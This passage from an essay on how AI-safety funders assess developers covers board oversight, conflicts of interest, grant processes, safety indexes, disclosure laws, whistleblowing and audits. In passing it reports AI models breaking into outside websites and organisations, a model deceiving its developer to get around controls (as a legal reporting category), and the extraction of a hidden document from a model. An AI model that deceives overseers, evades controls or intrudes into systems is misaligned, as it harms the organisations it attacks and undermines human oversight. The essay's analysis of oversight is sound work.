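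Part of the delay is understandable. Toner said that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, so the directors had to judge the pattern. Suppose a director is 10% confident that some chief executive is misleading the board, and each lapse is twice as likely if that is true. After two lapses the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. After five, they are 32:9, or 78%. An outsider who hears of one lapse in the news has hardly any reason to change their mind, while a director who has seen five may have reason to act. (The calculation treats the lapses as independent. A fair director would also count the occasions when the chief executive volunteered bad news.)

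OpenAI's directors may have had an earlier warning. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarises a *New York Times* article, which cited three people familiar with an attempt to push Altman out in 2021. They said that a senior scientist and other researchers went to the board to try to remove him, and left when they failed. The scientist then formed Anthropic. If they were right, the directors, who probably still included Karnofsky, knew something that would have mattered a great deal to donors. The pseudonymous reviewer who assessed the field that year could not see why the safety staff had needed to leave OpenAI, and he could not have learned the reason from a list of publications.

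Directors also miss things because they don't think to ask. In 2022, someone online asked Karnofsky, who had been an OpenAI director for about four years, whether the company had its staff sign non-disparagement agreements. He replied that he did not know and had not signed one himself. Two years later, press reports showed that OpenAI's executives had known about highly restrictive exit documents. A funder with a board seat could reasonably ask to see every standard contract that limits what staff may say, and arrange for staff to contact the director without going through management.

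Better access would not have answered every question about safety. In her deposition, reported from the trial by Lopatto (2026), Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry". She meant that no clear-cut test shows whether a model is safe. A director who receives every test result still has to judge whether the tests are any good.

### Friends, relatives and housemates

The 2017 grant announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

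These ties probably taught the foundation a lot. People who live with researchers hear which projects are going badly and which managers staff trust, years before it appears in print. The foundation expected its existing informal relationships with OpenAI's staff to help the two organisations communicate. Few people in 2017 understood both advanced AI research and its long-term risks, and a funder who refused to consult anyone with a friend at a leading lab would have ruled out most of them.

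But the same ties could easily have made the foundation too favourable. Its opinion that OpenAI was one of the two best candidates for a partnership depended largely on its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. They could have been biased without being dishonest, because people tend to join organisations they already think important and then hear their colleagues' reasons for thinking so every day. The advisers had been lukewarm about MIRI a few months earlier, and OpenAI received 20 times as much per year as MIRI had. That comparison is a reason to want a judgement from somebody with no connection to either organisation, though it doesn't prove favouritism, since the foundation was buying influence at OpenAI and only research at MIRI.

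Whether a funder should prefer a knowledgeable friend or an ignorant stranger depends partly on how many of each it can consult. Suppose insiders overrate a developer by 2 points on average, with a random error of about 1 point. Outsiders have no consistent bias but a random error of about 3 points. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the random error:

- one insider: 2² + 1² = 5
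- one outsider: 0² + 3² = 9
- the average of four insiders: 2² + 1²/4 = 4.25
- the average of four outsiders: 0² + 3²/4 = 2.25

A single insider judges more accurately than a single outsider, but four outsiders together do better than four insiders, because the outsiders' mistakes partly cancel out while the insiders all share the same bias. This assumes that the outsiders make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if they all read the same newspapers.

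If a funder knew that its friends were exactly 2 points too generous, it could subtract 2 and have the best estimate of all. But a disclosure shows only that a tie exists, not how large its effect is, and the direction of the effect can change. In 2017 Karnofsky's family gave him a reason to think well of OpenAI. By 2021 those relatives were building a competitor, and a reader who still relied on the old disclosure would have corrected Karnofsky's opinions in the wrong direction.

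The foundation could have kept the knowledge and reduced the bias by asking its two advisers at OpenAI to explain how the organisation worked, and leaving people without ties to OpenAI to decide how much the partnership was worth. Karnofsky's position was harder to fix, since he led the foundation and would also represent it on OpenAI's board. Another member of staff could have taken the seat, but would probably have had less influence over OpenAI's leaders.

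### What Anthropic's early investors could see

Shareholders can also learn things that the public cannot. A small stake in a private company usually brings little information, but an investor who leads a funding round can often negotiate regular financial reports or the right to attend board meetings. The identities of Anthropic's early mission-driven investors are much better documented than which of these rights they had, even for Jaan Tallinn, who led the first round.

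In 2023, despite his access, Tallinn had doubts about whether Anthropic should be doing its work at all, which suggests that access can leave basic questions unresolved. Donors should also be careful about treating his investment as a sign of approval, because he aimed to displace less careful investors, and that is a reason to buy shares even in a company one has doubts about.

Investors who do know more may not be free to share what they know, and they profit if others think well of the company. Grantmakers can also have ties to developers. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away, and the foundation's executive director was married to one of the company's founders. A donor who used the foundation's opinion of Anthropic or its competitors needed to know about both connections, even if neither influenced its decisions.

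### Letting a specialist fund choose

Most donors will never get a board seat or lead a funding round, but they can give to a specialist fund whose managers hear things that applicants would not publish. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, takes grant applications from individuals and organisations, and its donors need to judge one fund instead of dozens of research groups.

The pseudonymous reviewer who gave to this fund in 2021 found its public disclosure weak but its private disclosure adequate. His readers could not see the private information, and the fund might not have given an ordinary donor the same answers as a reviewer with a large readership.

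A donor who gives through the fund therefore needs to know less about research groups but has to assess the fund itself. This still helps if the fund is easier to assess than the groups it supports. The donor can check whether several years of its grants seem sensible and can ask people in the field, many of whom have dealt with its managers. Their praise is weaker evidence if they have received grants from the fund or hope to.

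### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Tallinn, uses a more formal method called the S-process. In the second half of 2021 it allocated $9.6 million this way. One of that round's advisers, whom SFF calls "recommenders", later published a detailed account of how it worked.

Tallinn listed candidates and chose the final group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. The recommenders reviewed the applications, declared their conflicts of interest and voted. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation but could not join the discussion or fund it. This used insiders' knowledge without giving them a direct say, as Open Philanthropy could have done with its advisers at OpenAI. The rule offered limited protection because another recommender could still fund the same organisation.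 It also covered only declared conflicts, and people in a small field have many friendships that they would not declare as conflicts.

Each recommender then described the value of funding an organisation with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between those points. If it is a straight line, the marginal value after x dollars is

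v(x) = a(1 − x/m)

where a is the value of the first dollar and m is the most the organisation could use. The recommenders met several times to discuss applications and revised their numbers as they went. The software pointed out where they disagreed. An imaginary organisation called "hold" stood for keeping the money for a later round.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, the funders decided how much money each recommender would direct using their own value curves, which expressed how much they wanted to defer to each recommender. The program then took turns on the recommenders' behalf. On each recommender's turn, it gave $1,000 to the organisation that recommender valued most at the margin, given what the organisation had already received, until the money ran out.

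Suppose recommenders A and B each direct $200,000. A loves charity X and sees no value in charity Y, while B thinks the opposite. Both consider charity Z decent. Their curves are straight lines, and they agree that each charity could use up to $400,000. A gives to X until it has $160,000. At that point, A values the next dollar to X at 6, the same as the first dollar to Z. A then divides the rest between X and Z, and B does the same with Y and Z. The table compares this result with what would happen if A and B averaged their curves and spent the $400,000 together.

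| Charity | First dollar's value to A | First dollar's value to B | Grant from the S-process | Grant from averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | $182,000 | $118,000 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | $182,000 | $118,000 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | $36,000 | $165,000 |

The S-process favours charities that one recommender is excited about over those that nobody minds, which averaging would favour. This makes sense if the best projects look strange to most experts, as MIRI's supporters believed about its work. But even a mediocre charity may find one admirer, as it may when a funder consults expert after expert. Discussion among the recommenders is the main protection against this.

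Applicants also had a reason to ask for too much. Suppose the money runs out when the next dollar is worth c to the recommender. Setting v(x) equal to c gives a grant of

x = m(1 − c/a)

With a = 10 and c = 5, an organisation receives half of what it says it could use. If it needs $200,000 and honestly says so, it gets $100,000. If it thinks of a way to spend another $200,000, it gets the full $200,000 it needed. Recommenders tried to compensate by adjusting their curves, but the one who described the round thought they had not fully succeeded. He also worried that organisations would feel obliged to spend what they received to justify their next request.

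In 2021, an SFF grant did not necessarily mean that some well-informed person loved the project, because recommenders had a lot of money to allocate and few obvious places to spend it. Any one recommender who controlled the whole sum would have handed back a substantial part. An application therefore mostly had to convince somebody that funding it was better than holding the money, and whether an organisation was good or outstanding affected the grants less than a small donor might expect.

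The same recommender thought that reputations and relationships within effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving, had heavily influenced the round, although SFF was not part of the movement. More than half of the money went to organisations that described themselves in the movement's terms. The recommenders had little time and already knew many of the applicants, so a vague remark that somebody might not be competent could do a lot of damage. He praised his colleagues' honesty and effort, but his account suggests that even a careful numerical process will mostly reproduce the beliefs its participants started with.

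### Can donors check the grantmakers?

The head of an AI policy advocacy group, who had relied on donors in the field, has criticised the field's five largest institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He found that hardly anyone on their AI safety teams had worked in mainstream philanthropy, and that nobody had made grants there. He also complained that he had never known what results they expected from about $2 million of his group's work. If they had told him in 2023, he might have changed his plans or declined the money.

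He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where every applicant could see the scoring sheet in advance. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The scores were public, so applicants could tell why they had lost. He wants AI safety funders to publish weighted criteria too, and to explain in writing when they depart from them. He sent the five funders a draft before publishing, and reported that several people had corrected details without changing his main point.

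A scoring sheet might reward whatever is easy to count, such as citations or meetings with officials, because nobody can count prevented AI catastrophes the way a county counts apartments. He concedes that grants for AI policy produce very little feedback. SFF's recommenders already leaned towards projects with a familiar story about their impact, and a published list of points could make that worse by teaching every applicant to tell the same story. He answers that funders have criteria anyway, and that unwritten criteria are harder to criticise and more likely to reflect the grantmaker's personal tastes. SFF's curves only partly meet his demand for written criteria, since they force a recommender to put a number on each grant but not to say where the number came from.

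Funders have a better reason to keep individual applications secret. Applicants may reveal hazardous ideas or disputes with former employers, and a published rejection could end a young researcher's career. But a fund could still publish its general criteria and state with each grant how many people assessed it, whether any of them had a conflict of interest, and what they expected the money to achieve. After a year or two, donors could compare those expectations with what the recipients had done.

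## Company disclosures and the ratings built on them

Donors without inside access can still read what the companies publish about themselves. Companies publish far more than they did when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, partly because the law now requires some disclosures. Two groups of researchers also turn these disclosures into ratings, which save funders a lot of reading, but any errors or omissions in the disclosures carry over into the ratings.

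### What frontier companies publish

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's own staff write it, normally when a new model comes out. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests, such as public benchmarks, on the released model. Tests for dangerous capabilities are much harder to repeat, because companies often run them on unreleased versions that don't refuse harmful requests.

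The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades nine leading companies, describes several gaps in this testing. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, meaning a controlled experiment on how much the model helps people cause real harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that the testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. Without that detail, a reader might have assumed that outside experts tested the model before OpenAI's staff began relying on it.

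A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. An outsider can check the wording and compare versions, but needs other evidence to learn whether the company keeps its promises. The thresholds for these capabilities are rarely numerical, so two honest readers of the same test results can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's framework also lets its leaders overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, so even a funder who learned the group's advice would not know what OpenAI had decided.

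Risk reports cover the dangers of a company's models more broadly, including models that only its staff use. Customers can't test those internal models, so a funder depends heavily on the report. Anthropic's framework provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. In its framework, Meta promises the authorities a summary of the risks from internal use, but only "as appropriate".

Companies have published incident reports for years, mostly about misuse by users. OpenAI released nine between February 2024 and February 2026, covering hackers, propagandists and others. These reports are informative, but catching a criminal makes a company look much better than having its own model break into a website. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It introduced its framework for reporting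 misaligned models only in September.

Outsiders can sometimes check a disclosure against the product. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the instructions that its chatbot receives before a user types anything. The programmer Simon Willison found that the published text left out the descriptions of the tools the model could use. Someone else extracted from one of Anthropic's models a document of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) that described the character the company wanted the model to have, and Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic. Such checks work only for models that the public can use.

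In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. A funder who worries about AI speeding up its own development would badly want to know whether this is true. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't inspect the work or repeat the ratings.

The February figure does offer a little reassurance. If the rater had often mistaken ordinary work for work that Claude led, the February share would have been higher. Suppose the rater makes that mistake 1% of the time and recognises 90% of the work that Claude really leads. If p is the true share in August, then

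0.9p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.26

and p is about 28%, close to the published figure. This assumes that the rater and its instructions stayed the same and that the work was no harder to classify in August. Anthropic could let outsiders rate a random sample of tasks without publishing them. Until then, a funder can treat the rise as Anthropic's opinion of its own progress, and should not build a forecast on the exact percentage.

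### Share-offering documents

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The company and its lawyers write the statement, which must include audited accounts, executive pay, the main shareholders, deals with insiders, important contracts and the risks that would matter to an investor. SEC staff review it for completeness but do not vouch for its accuracy. Investors can sue if it misstates or omits something material, so the company has a stronger reason to be careful than when it writes a blog post.

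An offering document from Anthropic or OpenAI is useful for its accounts, which the tax return of OpenAI's charity never included, and for the exact powers of the bodies meant to protect the company's mission. It is less useful on safety. The rules require the company to disclose its total research spending, but not how much of it goes to safety research. Lawyers also list every risk they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't mean the directors expect one. A company can submit its first draft confidentially and doesn't have to make the filing public until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so an announcement that it has filed confidentially gives funders almost no new information.

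### What the law requires, and who gets to see it

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, duties under the AI Act began in August 2025. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

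| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| If there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where these help to manage the risks |
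| What only regulators get | Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use | Incident reports | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |

The main duties in California's law apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. In public reports, these companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain in general terms what they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in sales. A finding that the company had lied would probably hurt it more than the fine.

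Under the EU code, a company must include a model's system prompt in the report it sends to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI and Google signed the code, but neither publishes its system prompts. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare a model's instructions with its behaviour when a donor cannot.

The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. California and New York require reports in four situations:

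- someone is killed or injured because of theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work);
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a company loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare website probably fits none of the categories of incident that developers must report. Nobody was hurt, and it is unclear whether the model deceived anyone at OpenAI. Even with a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI could have concluded that it had nothing to report. Incident reports in California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without companies' names, so funders will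 be able to learn how common serious incidents are but not which developers had them.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents. They also emailed a 35-question survey to the nine companies, and five answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

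| Company | Overall score | Grade | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- | No |
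| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The index itself is a better source for these scores than news coverage. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated agency story, mistakenly swaps the ranks of two companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

Anthropic's policy on whistleblowing is one of the few places where a reader can follow a company's score from the beginning. Staff at the institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, in five groups. Anthropic averaged 8.25 for its reporting channels, 7 for protection against retaliation, 3 for how it investigates reports, 0 for checks on the system itself and 10 for provisions specific to AI. The overall score is the average of the five groups:

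(8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 5.65

The institute rounds this to 5.7. The reviewers saw it alongside three other governance indicators: Anthropic's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, and how it has treated staff who raised concerns. Their grades for Anthropic's governance averaged a B. Outsiders can't tell how much the 5.7 contributed to that average, because the individual grades are confidential and the reviewers chose their own weights.

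The last step is to average the six domains. Anthropic's letters were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which are worth

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, probably because the institute averages the reviewers' exact grades and prints the highest letter that the average reaches, so a printed B can mean anything from 3.0 to just under 3.3. All nine companies' scores fit this rule. It also explains why the table gives OpenAI a C, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the text of the index calls it a C+.

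Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. In a domain graded by three reviewers, if one had graded Anthropic a full letter higher, its total would have risen by 1/3 × 1/6, or about 0.06, enough for a B-. Small differences can also change the rankings on individual indicators. Google's whistleblowing policy scored 5.6, just behind Anthropic's, but the institute lists 10 for each of Google's four AI-specific points and 9 as their average. With an average of 10, Google would have scored 5.8 and come first. A funder can rely on the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but not on gaps of a tenth of a point.

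### Safety, openness or willingness to answer a survey?

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that did not, averaging 1.83 against 0.58. Answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but if reviewers weighed those ten equally, it would add at most about 0.07 points, a sixtieth of the total. Z.ai answered the survey except for the questions on whistleblowing, and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

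The survey matters more when it supplies evidence for other indicators. Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblowing policy, but it described one in its survey answers and scored 5.6. OpenAI, which publishes its policy, scored 5.4. Mistral says on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but it published no details and did not answer the survey. It scored 0.5. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so a low score can mean either a bad policy or an undisclosed one.

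Zero is a harsh estimate of a silent company. If four of nine companies stay silent, the s/(1 + s) rule, where s is the silent share, gives each of them 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring silence as zero may still make sense if the aim is to make companies talk, and the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A funder who only wants the best guess about a company should score silence above zero.

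The difference between openness and safety is clearest in the "current harms" domain, the closest the index gets to measuring results. Its nine indicators include safety benchmarks, privacy and documented incidents. Meta came fourth overall but did worse in this domain than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a safety framework. The institute calls its measure of harm incomplete and suspects that it understates the true amount. Its reviewers also counted military work among current harms and criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A funder who approves of such work would need to regrade the domain.

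The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Anthropic's models had already begun breaking into outside organisations by then, but the company didn't disclose this until 30 July, so the reviewers gave it the best grade without knowing about the break-ins. No index built on disclosures could have avoided this. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, must assume that official reports are truthful, and often can't distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly recommends using the index more to judge how a supplier is run than to choose a product.

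Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute. One of the 37 is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but no leader of any other graded company did. Donors should also know that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first funding round. There is no sign that this tie influenced the seven reviewers, whom the institute says it chose partly for their lack of conflicts of interest.

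Mistral told the AFP news agency that the rating framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV. Mistral lets anyone download and modify its models, so it can't control them after release as OpenAI can. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model. But it does not explain Mistral's last place, since Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models and scored higher. A company that releases open models can also publish a safety framework. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

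An index that rewards published promises could mark Chinese companies down for operating under a different system, since they tend to face binding rules at home and make fewer voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to correct for this, but let them decide how much weight to give it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A separate index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only openness. Companies get one point for each yes on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including their training data, their models and how people use them. The scores are easier to check than a panel's letter grades because a reader can look for the disclosure behind each point. But a company that disclosed all of this could get full marks even if its model were dangerous.

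Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the top scorers among ten companies received between 47 and 54 in the index's first edition, in 2023. Six months later, the eight companies that the researchers scored again had gained 19 points on average, so the index may have persuaded some of them to disclose more. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies, which scored 40 on average. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes this as a significant fall from the year before.

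Part of the fall may come from changes in the test. The project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers added new indicators and raised the bar for several old ones to make sure that disclosures were useful. A company that published the same information as before could therefore lose points. The researchers also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. If nine returning companies averaged 50 and the four newcomers averaged 20, the overall average would be about 41 even if the nine had not changed. To judge whether a company has become more secretive, a funder should compare its answers to questions that stayed the same.

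Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) handled a conflict of interest well in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states that the team had finished all the scores before then, that he took no part afterwards, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. These details are more useful than a bare disclosure because readers can judge how much the conflict could have affected Google's score.

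Donors cannot learn an organization's counterfactual impact from either index. A company can publish an excellent framework and still speed up a dangerous race, and neither index covers small research charities. Donors can use the indexes mainly to see which documents exist and which are missing.

### What employees are free to say

Employees can contradict a company's documents if they are allowed to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and its paperwork let it cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. For some, those shares were most of what they owned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell why so few former employees complained.

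After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former staff from their promises. Later that year it published a policy on raising concerns, which it updated in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave the policy full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for offering a hotline run by an outside company. The policy scored 7 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety problems. It scored 0 both for two-way anonymous contact with investigators and for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies.

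Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, while Meta has enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. A good written policy is little evidence of how a company treats people who use it. The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. But some of that evidence consists of allegations, and the index also lists a Google employee's whistleblowing claim that a London tribunal dismissed.

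The reviewers disagreed about what to conclude about companies with no reported cases. Some saw nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave them credit for having no known incidents of retaliation. That credit seems too generous, because staff at a company with no safe channel may never report anything.

California's SB 53 now bars companies from punishing some employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois' SB 315 contains similar provisions. But California's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it doesn't cover reports to donors or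 journalists. An engineer who calls a funder to complain about rushed safety tests may still lose their job.

A funder should begin by asking a developer whether any current or former employee has signed a non-disparagement agreement, whether staff may reveal that such an agreement exists, and whether the company will give named people written permission to discuss safety with the funder. If former employees are free to speak and still have little to criticise, that is evidence in the company's favour.

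### Can compulsory transparency drive out good charities?

Transparency can have a drawback that none of these rules or ratings take into account. *The Dark Side of Transparency* (Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier, 2023) models many charities with different missions. Each has a sincere founder who relies on local workers, and the workers may divert some of the money. The founder can prevent this by monitoring them, but monitoring costs more in some charities than in others.

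If donors can see how much money each charity loses, they favour the cleaner ones. All charities then have a reason to monitor more. But charities that are expensive to monitor lose donations to the others, which makes monitoring less worthwhile for them, and some give up their missions.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Let D be a charity's donations and m the share of the remaining money that monitoring protects. Monitoring costs vm, so the amount that reaches the cause is

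m(D − vm)

Suppose charities A and B each raise $100,000, and full monitoring would cost A $20,000 and B $80,000. A monitors fully and delivers $80,000. B does best by spending $50,000 on monitoring, which protects 62.5% of the remaining money, so it delivers about $31,000. Donors then learn these figures and move $40,000 from B to A. A now delivers $120,000. B can no longer afford as much monitoring, so it protects only 37.5% of what remains and delivers about $11,000. The amount B delivers per dollar raised falls from 31 cents to 19, so more donors will leave.

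Total delivery rises from about $111,000 to $131,000, which should please a donor who cares equally about both causes, but a donor who cares mainly about B's cause is worse off. In the full model, the loss of variety outweighs the gain from cleaner charities when differences in monitoring costs are moderate. Presumably, no charity drops out when the differences are small, and when they are very large, the charities that are expensive to monitor were achieving little anyway.

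The result does not apply directly to California's or New York's laws, which mainly bind rich companies that a reporting requirement would not put out of business. It is more relevant to what funders demand from small research groups. An organisation that tests models can easily show donors its results, while one that does abstract or hazardous research, as MIRI did, may need weeks of an expert's time to show that its work is useful. If every funder insisted on public results, the second kind of group would lose funding even if its research were better.

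The comparison has limits. Donors to AI safety groups worry less about stolen money than about poor or harmful research, and a group that disappears because nobody can tell whether it helps may be no great loss. Aldashev and colleagues also assume that founders are sincere, but a charlatan benefits from a rule that excuses secretive groups from disclosure. A funder can address both worries by asking for proof that suits the work. For example, a group with secret results could submit to a confidential review, paid for by its funders, and publish only its accounts, the reviewers' names and their overall verdict.

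## Independent audits and embedded evaluators

Raters who publish scores for AI companies largely take the companies' documents on trust. An auditor whom a company allows to see its internal records can check the documents against them and tell the public whether they match, without revealing confidential details.

### Certification as a remedy

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) proposes certification as a remedy for information asymmetry in AI. A certifier attests that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated criteria, usually after an independent assessor has checked. Outsiders then need to trust the certifier instead of judging every developer themselves, much as buyers in Akerlof's model could rely on a merchant who guarantees quality.

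Economists use the term credence attributes for facts that outsiders can discover, but only with difficulty. For example, one user can't tell whether a model treats different groups fairly, but a researcher who runs thousands of queries can. Potemkin attributes are facts that even a very skilled evaluator can't discover without inside information, such as how thoroughly a company tested a model before release. Most of what funders want to know about AI developers falls into this second category, including whether staff followed the safety framework.

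Certification can fail because the certificate is false, or because it is true but the criteria don't serve their purpose. To prevent false certificates, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by independent experts who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for firms that fail them. They cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental standard, which found that certified firms were more likely to have environmental management practices and that firms with those practices performed better. The better firms may have been more likely to seek certificates, but that wouldn't matter much to a funder who only needs to know which firms are better. However, researchers can measure a factory's pollution, and they have no comparable measure of whether an AI company has made a catastrophe less likely.

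### From a secret to a published conclusion

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would verify the companies' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with relevant standards. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit if companies bought more audits.

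Suppose a developer claims it tests every new model for dangerous capabilities before its staff can use it. The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope, meaning the question, period and systems the audit will cover. A narrow scope can make a true conclusion misleading. If the auditor examines only the company's best-known product, a good result provides little evidence about the models that only staff use.

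The auditor then needs access to a list of models, the test records and the people who approved each release. The developer can protect its secrets by lending the auditor a monitored laptop, keeping the most sensitive papers in its own office, or showing different material to different members of the audit team. Software may eventually let auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which develops such software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues think that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

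An auditor can rarely check everything, so testing usually involves a sample. Suppose the developer skipped its tests for 2% of a very large number of internal releases. If the auditor checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

With 150 releases, it rises to 95%. But a larger sample won't help if the developer left the embarrassing releases off the list. The auditor needs a separate record to check that the list is complete. Computing records can help because unlisted models also use processors.

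The developer reads a draft before publication, as MIRI did in 2016. Letting the developer remove a trade secret is reasonable, but letting it block the whole report is much more dangerous, because a funder who sees three favourable audits could not tell whether the developer had blocked a fourth that was unfavourable.

The published report should state the audit's scope, its conclusion, the reasons for it and how confident the auditor is. Directors, and in some cases regulators, can receive the full version. A funder might learn, without seeing any test questions, that the auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor should also say what would make the conclusion out of date, such as a new version of the model.

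### What each level of access can establish

A researcher with access only to a public model can test how it behaves with its safeguards on. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance above that. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What an auditor could find | What an auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months with several versions of one system, some safeguards off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety measures | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
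| 2. Moderate | Months with test logs, computing records, records of decisions and staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years of access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
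| 4. Very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

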